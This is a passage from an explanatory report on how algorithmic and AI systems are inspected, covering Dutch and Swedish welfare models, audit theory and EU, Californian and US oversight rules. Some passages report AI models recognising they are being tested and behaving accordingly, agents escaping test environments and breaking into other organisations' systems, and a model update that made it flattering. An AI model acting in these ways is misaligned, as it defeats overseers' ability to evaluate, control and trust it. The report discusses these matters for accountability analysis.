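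Few protesters had probably read the technical report. But unlike the Swedish parents, they each had a personal result and their teachers' predictions to compare it with. Statisticians and journalists used the report to explain why small classes had done well, which turned individual complaints into a case against the method. Publication probably made the criticism better informed, but the students would have been angry without it.

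### Separating visibility from results

The four systems differ in what outsiders could see, but none of them had a good outcome, which limits any conclusion about trust.

| System | What outsiders could see while it was in use | How long the authority used it |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Inputs, purpose, documents and code | A pilot of a few months |
| Rotterdam | Little | About four years |
| Sweden | Almost nothing | About 12 years |
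| England | Outline in advance, full method with the results | Four days |

Testing whether openness builds trust would also require examples of both open and closed systems that worked well. Such systems must exist, but journalists rarely investigate them, so the cases that reach the public are a poor sample. The table fits the idea that authorities abandon visible systems sooner, but even that is uncertain because Amsterdam's system was a trial that the city had planned to evaluate, and England's produced all its results at once.

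People inside government found bias in the three welfare models before outsiders did. Amsterdam's developers found it in their own model, Rotterdam's tests showed that some groups were overrepresented among people with high scores, and ISF found unequal treatment in Sweden. All three had access to data that journalists had to fight for or could see only as totals. Finding bias did not always end a model's use. The Swedish agency dismissed its supervisor's report and kept its model for about seven more years, while Amsterdam stopped within months of the pilot.

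Public anger seems to have followed results that people could recognise. England published its grading method and faced protests within a day, while the Swedish agency published nothing and faced no comparable protests. Results also mattered most in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Martin and Waldman. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of secrecy, because exam grades affected hundreds of thousands of families at once, whereas benefit claimants are fewer, poorer and often unaware of one another.

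The reporters tested models but did not survey residents about their trust. The closest evidence comes from surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, which the Max Planck Society summarises. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a person's decision and getting a faster one from AI with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. People on benefits rejected the AI significantly more often than others. In both groups, the people who most resented AI in welfare decisions also had the least trust in governments that use it. This fits the Dutch experience, where distrust of a system spread to the state, but the effect could also run the other way, because people who already distrust the state have reason to fear its algorithms.

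### Two readings of Amsterdam

On one reading, openness worked in Amsterdam. The city tested its model in public view, found it could not show the model was fair, and dropped it after scoring no more than about 1,600 people. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Officials who expect to answer for a result have a reason to act on it, and the Swedish agency's managers apparently did not feel that pressure.

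This reading gives too much credit to the outside inspectors, whose findings came out in June 2025, about 18 months after the decision. The city's own tests revealed the problem. Openness mattered mainly because it made the results awkward to ignore.

On the other reading, openness led the city to drop a project worth continuing. De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. They had grounds for this, because the evidence of bias was uncertain and one fault looked easy to fix. The model's cut-off for flagging people was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised it. The city also went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to flag women and Dutch nationals wrongly. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project,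 pointed out that returning to them was also a decision. It drew less attention because caseworkers had never had to pass a published test.

Another year of adjustments might have produced a fairer model, but it would not have won over the Participation Council, which mainly objected to profiling applicants at all when so few commit fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also argued that balancing errors between nationalities could hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing council member, said that the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start. If its members would have distrusted an accurate model just as much, the pilot did not cause their distrust, and a better pilot would not have removed it.

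The second reading's strongest point is the double standard. Van der Vliet agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory, and said the council had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by the summer of 2025.

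## When is an inspection a good reason to trust?

A report on bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers would give residents a reason to trust the caseworkers only if its writers were free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and the city then had to respond. Sweden did not meet the second condition, because the benefits agency could reject its supervisor's finding of unequal treatment and keep its model. Knowing only that an official body had inspected the model gave parents no more reason to trust it.

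In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines an actor as accountable only if it must explain itself to a forum that can question and judge it, and if it may then face consequences. Otherwise it is only providing information. The forum need not punish anyone, as long as the actor knows it could face consequences. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot impose any and still get mistakes corrected, and because having to answer questions in front of television cameras can be a penalty. The consequences can also come from another body. For example, audit offices often have no power beyond exposing waste, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

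*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. The charter of 1215 set up a forum of 25 barons. If the king or his officials broke the charter's terms, any four of the 25 could demand redress from him, and the barons could back the demand with force. Few people who inspect AI systems have comparable powers.

### What the forum needs

Each part of Bovens's definition sets a requirement for an inspection. A forum can check an explanation only if it has access to what the explanation is about. To ask useful questions, it needs competence and enough independence to ask unwelcome ones. To judge, it needs criteria agreed in advance. For consequences to follow, it has to publish its findings, and somebody needs the power to act on them.

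Without access, an inspector can only repeat what the owner says. It also matters whether the owner is obliged to provide access. Amsterdam voluntarily let reporters choose their own tests and could have stopped at any point. Rotterdam stopped giving access before inspectors had the results that would have shown whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often. If owners can end an inspection when the questions become difficult, the published findings will mostly cover easier questions.

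Access to a model is more common than the competence to understand it. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) draws on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and industry. One developer of Pensim2, a British pensions policy model, knew that its parameters came from a regression but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them. A visiting inspector will struggle to explain a model's numbers if the people who work on it every day cannot.

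The most competent inspectors are often close to the people they inspect. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2 and was well placed to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type of model was the right one, though they do not show that the review missed anything. The problem is likely to be worse with AI because, as Pamuk pointed out, the experts often work for the companies that build the systems.

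Money can compromise an auditor's independence more directly. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools. According to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), HireVue also decided what the audit would cover. An owner who knows where a system is weak can leave that part out of the contract, so an audit can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

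Critics also complained that the HireVue audit was too general to support any specific allegation or demand. A useful criterion is one that a system can fail. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring, for example, a tool that selects 50% of the men who apply should select at least 40% of the women. Anyone can check this from the selection rates. But a tool that chose applicants by lottery would usually pass too, so passing is no evidence that a tool chooses good workers. When a criterion is chosen matters as much as how precise it is. If Amsterdam had picked its definition of fairness after seeing the results, it could have picked the one measure of four on which its first model seemed to treat Dutch applicants more harshly than others.

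Some inspections end in a report that only the client sees. Luminos.Law, an American firm that assesses AI for large companies, markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Confidentiality may help the client, because its staff can admit problems freely and then fix them. But the public cannot tell whether a company's report was clean or damning.

Even government bodies vary widely in their power to act. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined TikTok £12.7 million over its use of children's data. The US standards agency NIST has written influential guidance on the risks of AI but cannot make anyone follow it.

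### The people who have to rely on it

Even when an inspection meets all these conditions, the public may learn nothing from it if nobody outside pays attention. Kemper and Kolkman argue that disclosure achieves little without a critical audience, meaning people with the time, skill and will to find fault. Their best example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could explore. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that the model's openness led people to contest its results less.

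That was the developers' impression, and nobody measured it. It is plausible, though, because people get a false sense of understanding from explanations they have not read. Openness had become a reason to believe a model that hardly anyone had checked. Such trust can still be warranted if a few capable critics do check the model, would report problems, and would be heard. These conditions matter more than the number of readers.

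Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing*. Transparency as an ideal assumes that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can control it. Either assumption can fail. An organisation can answer a request for its records with so many documents that nobody finds the relevant one. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, even engineers with complete access could not say exactly where the fault lay.

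The second step fails when exposure does not hurt the company. Companies that trade in personal data have survived years of calls for openness, partly because their business does not depend on the goodwill of the people whose data they sell. Ananny and Crawford warn that people may become cynical if bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it. They also object that the ideal of transparency leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and compare systems. Mary Louis could have done all that and still had to accept the landlord's choice of scoring company.

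These are good reasons not to treat disclosure as a substitute for accountability. They apply less to an inspector with the skill to interpret records and the power to act on them, but some remain, since even an expert can see every part of a system without understanding it. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the model as well as the code. The most important facts about the AMS's job-seeker scores came from looking there.

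The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that trust is worth having only if people place it in those who deserve it, so an audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is not worth having. She says audits should give organisations a reason to behave well and give everyone else evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Evidence that does the first job may be useless for the second. Her example is the consent form that patients sign before treatment, which satisfies the rules and protects the doctor from liability, but which many patients cannot understand.

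Simplified results can hide questionable assumptions. School league tables are easy to read, but ranking schools by average exam passes assumes that a good grade is worth the same in every subject, which many people doubt. O'Neill also rejects "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters" as a solution.

A borrower cannot assess a lender's model, even from a simplified description, but can assess much about an inspection of it: who chose the inspector and who paid, what would have counted as failing, how many lenders failed, and what happened to them. People who work with technology seem to look for such signs. Among the 16 interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap*, trust in a label for AI models depended partly on the issuer's credibility, but they disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify themselves.

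O'Neill observes that for decades governments had demanded more and more accountability to raise trust, while polls generally showed trust falling. She suspects that the evidence these accountability systems produce is of little use to ordinary people. The polls are weak support for this because, as she argues, they record attitudes that need not respond to evidence.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how to work out an inspection's value to the public. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are sound. A careful inspector passes 95% of the sound systems and 20% of the unsound ones. A lax inspector passes all the sound systems and 90% of the unsound ones.

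| | Careful inspector | Lax inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems that pass | 76 | 80 |
| Unsound systems that pass | 4 | 18 |
| All passes | 80 | 98 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is sound | 95% | 82% |
| Failures | 20 | 2 |

Before any inspection, a system picked at random has an 80% chance of being sound. A pass from the careful inspector raises that to 95%, while a pass from the lax one raises it only to 82%. The lax inspection does little harm to people who know it is lax. But people who mistake its passes for careful ones will expect about 5 unsound systems among the 98 that passed, when there are 18.

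Suppose a careful inspector fails 20 systems and a lax one fails 2. Their certificates look the same, but if both publish their failures, a person with no technical knowledge can see the difference. This is the kind of evidence O'Neill asks for.

The number of failures can mislead, though, because an inspector who failed 20 systems at random would publish as many failures as a careful one. The random inspector's passes would be no evidence that a system was sound. Somebody therefore has to re-examine a sample of the passes. A thorough check of 50 passed systems would find, on average, two or three unsound ones if the inspector was careful, about nine if the inspector was lax, and ten if the inspector chose at random.

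A pass also justifies less trust where most systems are bad. If only 30 of the 100 were sound, the careful inspector would pass about 28 or 29 of those and 14 of the others, so a system that passed would have a 67% chance of being sound. That is lower than the chance in the first example before any inspection. A strict inspector cannot make up for an industry that mostly builds bad systems, at least until failed inspections drive some of those systems out.

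Letting owners choose their inspector can undermine even honest inspections. Suppose both inspectors compete for the original 100 systems. The owners of the 20 unsound systems all go to the lax inspector, and the owners of the 80 sound ones split evenly. The careful inspector passes 38 of 40 systems, all of them sound. The lax inspector passes 58 of 60, but only 40 of those 58 (69%) are sound. Each publishes two failures, so the public can no longer tell the inspectors apart by counting failures. If the mark showed only "passed", without the inspector's name, a system carrying it would have an 81% chance of being sound, compared with 80% for all the systems. Independence therefore matters even when inspectors are honest, because an owner with something to hide can choose one who is bad at the job.

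### When the chance of an inspection is enough

Inspectors cannot examine everything, but they may not need to. Bovens points out that many actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust their conduct in advance. Whether they do so depends on what they stand to lose.

Suppose an operator could save €200,000 by skipping the tests that would make its system sound, and would lose €2 million in fines and contracts if an inspector failed it. The careful inspector fails 80% of unsound systems, but also 5% of sound ones. Skipping the tests therefore raises the operator's chance of failing an inspection by 75 percentage points. In general, skipping does not pay if

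p × (d − e) × L > S

where p is the chance of an inspection, d and e are the chances that the inspector fails an unsound and a sound system, L is the loss from failing, and S is the saving. With the careful inspector, the left side exceeds €200,000 once p is above 13.3%, so inspecting one system in seven would be enough. The lax inspector fails 10% of unsound systems and no sound ones. Even if the lax inspector visited every operator, the expected loss would be €200,000, which only equals the saving.

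The size of the loss matters just as much. If a failure cost the operator €250,000, skipping the tests would still be profitable even with the careful inspector visiting everyone. Inspections would not deter anyone if a failure cost nothing, as in the Swedish case.

The calculation assumes that operators know the odds and act on them rationally. It also assumes that passing an inspection is nearly the same as running a sound system, but the stronger the incentive, the more effort operators will put into passing. O'Neill cites English schools, where the government gave test results so much importance that, in her view, the tests distorted the education they were supposed to measure.

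### Inspections for show

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s and spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. His subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, expresses the worry that much of this checking is ceremony. Verma and colleagues quote his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". An auditor needs records to check, so the organisation produces them, and the auditor may end up checking the records instead of the work. A lender could have minutes of every meeting about fairness and a signed form for every test, and still turn people down because of their postcodes.

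Verma and colleagues also cite Brian Pentland, who wrote in 1993 that audits turn something untrustworthy into a form that auditors and the public "can be comfortable with". For people who never examine a system, trust may consist only of that comfort, so a ceremony may produce it just as well as a real inspection would.

Critics of AI companies call it "audit washing" when a company deliberately uses an audit to look accountable without changing anything that matters. Birhane and colleagues report that critics made this kind of accusation against HireVue, saying it had misrepresented what its auditor, ORCAA, had found and had not gone far enough. HireVue did announce changes, including an end to analysing applicants' faces, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

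Birhane and colleagues concluded that only some AI audits lead to accountability, and that effects such as a recall, a redesign or a ban are fairly uncommon. They give no percentage, partly because it is hard to trace what an audit caused. Their review covered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and the work of law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and governments.

Academic audits usually had no clear effect, and many did not aim at one. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts used some form of the word "bias", but only 14% mentioned accountability. *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software, did have a clear effect. It named the companies whose products it tested, and some of them then improved those products. Birhane and colleagues think that naming a target and making a specific demand matter more than whether the auditor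 works inside or outside the company. Inside auditors can examine a system before its release but may fail to persuade their managers to act, while companies can easily ignore outside auditors.

Journalists had the most effect. Investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools to target housing advertisements. They also contributed to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, won a court order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities.

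This ranking is less certain than it sounds. The two news organisations are among the most prominent in the field, so they were likely to have successes to report, and Birhane and colleagues did not count the organisations' investigations that led nowhere. Credit is also hard to assign. Birhane and colleagues list the withdrawal of England's exam grades among the achievements of Foxglove, a campaigning law firm, but thousands of angry students and their families were also pressing the government.

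Writing a year later, Kun thinks that neither markets nor laws are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. By contrast, Wi-Fi equipment makers submit their products to testing because nobody would buy a hotspot that worked with only some devices, and car owners accept inspections because the law requires them.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that even without a regulator, insurers, investors and large buyers could demand evidence of safety, and charge more or walk away if they don't get it. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone places, owners made improvements such as new roofs to lower their premiums. An insurer that had to pay for a scoring company's lawsuits would have good reason to prefer a careful inspector to a lax one. But it would care only about harm that leads to a claim, and a tenant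 who never learns that an algorithm ranked her will not file one. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect the public.

### Can a weak audit become a strong one?

Defenders of weak audits can reply that they can lead to stronger ones. Even a superficial audit gets an organisation to start keeping records, which a more demanding inspector can use later. Starting early matters because, as Hauer and colleagues noted, people often cannot document an old dataset afterwards. A weak audit also trains auditors and gives employees an official occasion to raise doubts about a system. Power himself argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them.

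Rotterdam offers some support. An outsider might have doubted the independence of the city's internal auditors, but they criticised the welfare model before the independent audit office did.

A weak audit can reduce demand for a better one. A minister who can point to a certificate is under less pressure to pay for an inspectorate, and firms that earn money from easy passes have a reason to oppose stricter rules. One case from Rotterdam cannot show which outcome is more common. The audit's design probably makes a difference, because a report that lists only what went well hides the audit's weaknesses, and nobody has a reason to fix them. If the report also states what the auditors did not examine, the next inspector knows where to begin and readers know how little the pass covers.

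### Trade secrets, privacy and gaming

Companies and agencies have some good reasons to resist inspection. Kun accepts that disclosure can conflict with intellectual property, privacy and safety. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci kept his submarine designs secret because he expected people to use them for murder. A developer could make a similar safety argument for not disclosing exactly how a filter blocks requests for help with weapons.

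Trade secrets are a reason to limit who sees a system, but not to exclude everyone. Bovens's forum is a particular body, so the actor can explain itself there without telling its competitors. In CK's case, the Court of Justice similarly let an authority or a court examine the alleged secrets. Ananny and Crawford call the choice between complete secrecy and total openness false. They contrast WikiLeaks, which released a whole database of military records from Afghanistan, with Edward Snowden, who let journalists he trusted decide which surveillance documents to publish. Limited access makes the public depend on the inspector, so it is even more important to publish the criteria, the failures and the inspector's sources of income, none of which is the company's secret.

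Privacy is a harder problem, because the data an inspector most needs are often the most sensitive. Nobody can check whether a lender treats ethnic groups equally without knowing, or at least estimating, its applicants' ethnicity. Amsterdam protected applicants by giving reporters only totals, which the reporters had no way to check. Totals also don't protect people in small groups, since a rate for a group of two can reveal something about both of them. Groups this small, such as migrant women with a particular disability, may be the ones most at risk of unfair treatment. An inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could look at the individual records, which a newspaper usually cannot.

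The Swedish agency argued that disclosure would lead to gaming, where people use what they learn to avoid detection. The strength of this argument depends on what is disclosed. If a model ignores every claim below a certain sum, cheats who know the sum can keep their claims under it. But Rotterdam's model raised people's scores for being female or having children, and people would not change these things to lower their scores. Publishing error rates for different groups doesn't show anyone how to cheat either. The risk of gaming can therefore justify keeping some cut-offs and weights from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping anything from an inspector bound to secrecy.

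Owners can game an inspection too. O'Neill observes that people who are untrustworthy have to hide it, because otherwise nobody would rely on them, so an inspector should expect the worst systems to come with the most reassuring paperwork. One precaution is to publish the criteria in advance but keep the test cases secret until after the inspection. Even that may not be enough for the most capable models. Claude Mythos 5.2 often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so an inspector could record good behaviour that was partly a response to the inspection, even if nobody at the company intended this.

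## Who can inspect AI systems today, and what must they be shown?

A company that knows what inspectors are testing can prepare for it. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to switch off logging of what the Commission's inspectors do with the model. This would make it harder for the developer to learn what the inspectors asked, though a model like Claude Mythos 5.2 could still guess that it was being tested.

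The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many tasks. It has another for *high-risk systems*, which organisations use for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. In the United States, California requires the largest developers to publish documents, while the federal government seeks access to models before release. The table shows the position in December 2026.

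| Arrangement | Who may look | At what, and when | What the public sees | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the running model, its code and weights, since August 2026 | A summary of the training content | A fine, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities, and the Commission for some systems | Documents, data, premises and the system; most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | An entry in a database that does not exist yet | A fine, or an order to withdraw the system |
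| California, most powerful models | Nobody has a right to test; the state receives reports | Summaries of risk assessments, and reports of serious incidents | A safety framework, and a report with each release | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| US federal framework | The federal government, by agreement | Leading models, up to 30 days before release | Almost nothing | No published rule |
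| Private evaluators | Whoever the developer invites | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Whatever the parties publish | Nothing binding |

### What developers of general-purpose models must show

The duties on these models began in August 2025. According to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an account of the Commission's guidance by the news site Arab 48, developers must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers whose models could cause harm on a very large scale must also look for weaknesses and possible misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. An open licence can excuse a developer from some of the documentation, unless its model is in this riskier group.

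The training summary is the only one of these documents that the public is sure to see. It covers the collection and preparation of data, out of the eight phases that Hauer and colleagues describe. It does not include test results or the developer's reasons for releasing the model.

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, starts by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a large-scale risk, the office can examine the model itself.

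The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access a developer may then have to give. Inspectors can ask for the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the means to read and change its internal state while they use it. They can have as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. This would let them look for a hidden rule like the one that accepts anyone who asks to borrow exactly £7,341. The list does not include training data, but some employees can presumably see them, so inspectors could ask for them too.

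The Commission must specify which components it wants to access and by what technical means, and the developer may not impose limits that would undermine the evaluation. This should prevent disputes like the one between Anthropic and IFPG over which of Claude's safeguards were active during tests of its voting information.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In an emergency, when a model appears to break the Act and could cause serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings.

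### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set was about safety, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office.

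A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had not produced the one document the public was sure to see. Some may not have been required to yet, because developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have extra time.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the companies it had written to. There is a case for withholding the names, since a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and people might treat it as one. But it also means that chatbot users cannot learn whether the company behind their chatbot is under scrutiny.

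The requests followed two disclosures. In July an AI agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

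The case may depend on whether the Act's exemption for some research activities applies, since both companies were testing models when the breaches happened. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applied, the Act would do little about models that cause harm before their release.

The Commission also wants to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an investigation could begin with information that a developer did not volunteer.

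### High-risk systems, later than planned

The high-risk rules would cover CK's score if an AI system had produced it, and would also cover tools like Eightfold's that vet job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

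The delay has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start has to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring software on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same software without meeting the new requirements.

Critics warned of this before the EU adopted the change. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system sold before the date might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and thought it would encourage companies to rush their riskiest systems to market.

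The size of the loophole depends on what counts as a significant change. A lender that retrains its scoring model every month might lose the exemption quickly, or it might argue that new numbers in the same structure don't change the design. Exempt systems are still subject to other laws, such as the data protection law under which CK won her case, which applies regardless of the AI Act's dates.

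Systems that public authorities already use must comply with the requirements by 2 August 2030. A city that introduced a welfare model like Rotterdam's in the summer of 2026 could use it for about four years, as Rotterdam did, and retire it before having to comply.

Even when the rules apply, an outside body will not examine most of these systems before people use them. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, independent bodies can currently assess only biometric ones, such as recognising faces or emotions. A credit-scoring company, for example, will assess its own system. For regulated products, the rules vary by product, and some manufacturers may also assess their own systems if they follow official standards.

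The Omnibus deals with one conflict of interest. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an independent assessment, the company pays for it but the Commission assigns the assessor, so the company can't choose a lenient one.

Afterwards, national authorities supervise and can inspect most systems. The AI Office does so for systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms. There are exceptions, for instance for policing and justice. The office's officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also order a company to explain its system and keep the relevant documents. A company that resists faces a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, which is up to about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion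 in yearly revenue.

The AI Office must publish its decisions in these cases, including decisions to close a case because it found no violation, and must name the company and any penalty. The public will therefore be able to count both violations and clearances, but not cases in which the office asked questions and never opened proceedings.

Equality bodies like the one that questioned the Austrian AMS can also request a system's documentation through the national authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. This gives them only documents that the company wrote. To compare a man's score with a woman's, they would still need someone to run the system.

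The Omnibus also allows more companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when other data isn't enough. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not give anyone else access. The last condition protects the people in the records, but it appears to prevent a lender that relies on this permission from sharing the data with an outside auditor. The lender could check how it treats ethnic groups, but the auditor would have to work from totals, as the reporters did in Amsterdam.

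### A public database that isn't there yet

The AI Act also requires companies to register many high-risk systems in an EU database before using them. Most of the information will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. Someone like CK could look up the system that scored her if she knew its name.

Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the EU's high-risk AI database will not open until the second half of 2027. The Omnibus postponed most high-risk duties but did not change the separate article on registration. Henning points out that companies may therefore have been required since August 2026 to register in a database that does not yet exist.

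A company can also decide that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use is on the Act's list. It must still register, but the Omnibus reduced the details it has to enter. The public will therefore see that the company has exempted itself, while national authorities can request the file containing its reasoning and assess it.

The Dutch Algorithm Register has a favourable entry for the abandoned Smart Check, which shows how such a database can mislead. Owners will also write the entries in the EU database, so its value to the public depends on whether authorities check a sample of entries against the systems. Few members of the public are likely to read the database, but it would help journalists and campaign groups, who now often have to find out that a system exists before they can ask about it.

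### California's reports

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law is about catastrophes, so people wrongly refused a flat or a phone contract cannot use it. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and that involves an AI model doing something such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

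A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges these risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes the developer's promises enforceable. But this also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise only to "consider" certain tests is hard to break.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The law does not require outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

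The same duty applies when a developer substantially modifies an existing model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and describes its criteria in its framework. A company that expected a change to be subtle, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, could therefore conclude that it did not need a new report.

Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents, leaving out anything that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

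The definition of an incident is narrow. If an AI agent escapes and hacks another company without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if the agent deceived the developer to get around its controls and made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 may therefore have fallen outside the definition, depending on how the agents escaped and what the tests were for.

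California's law also gives no official the right to test a model, see its weights or enter an office. The state can penalise false statements, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith, but it would first have to discover them, most likely through employees. The law forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company.

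California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The largest is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The EU's 3% of revenue would come to $15 million for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California's main duties cover, and $600 million for one with $20 billion. California's limit would be $1 million per violation for both. If a developer could save $2 million by skipping a safety step in its framework, skipping it would be profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught, unless the attorney general counted several violations or the publicity drove customers away.

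### Federal testing without public results

The federal government has taken a less formal approach. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

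Developers have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary framework if the federal government can take their products off the market for 19 days. The federal government may therefore have more power over a release than California does. But in November The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the framework operates (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

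Secret inspections can still protect people. If officials find that a model helps users attack power stations and the developer fixes it, people are safer whether or not they hear about it. Publishing the details of such a test could help attackers, so there are good reasons to keep some results confidential.

Secret inspections do much less to support warranted trust, because such trust has to depend on what the inspectors find. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was public, but it could have meant that officials had found a danger, were being cautious, or had a dispute with the company. The models' return could have meant that Anthropic had fixed a fault or that officials had changed their minds. An observer who cannot tell which explanation is right has learned little about whether the models are safe.

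The withdrawal may have reassured people anyway, as news of enforcement by two of the three regulators did in the Dutch experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, though the people in that experiment at least knew that an organisation had broken the rules. If people feel safer simply because they have seen officials act forcefully, an arbitrary decision would reassure them just as much.

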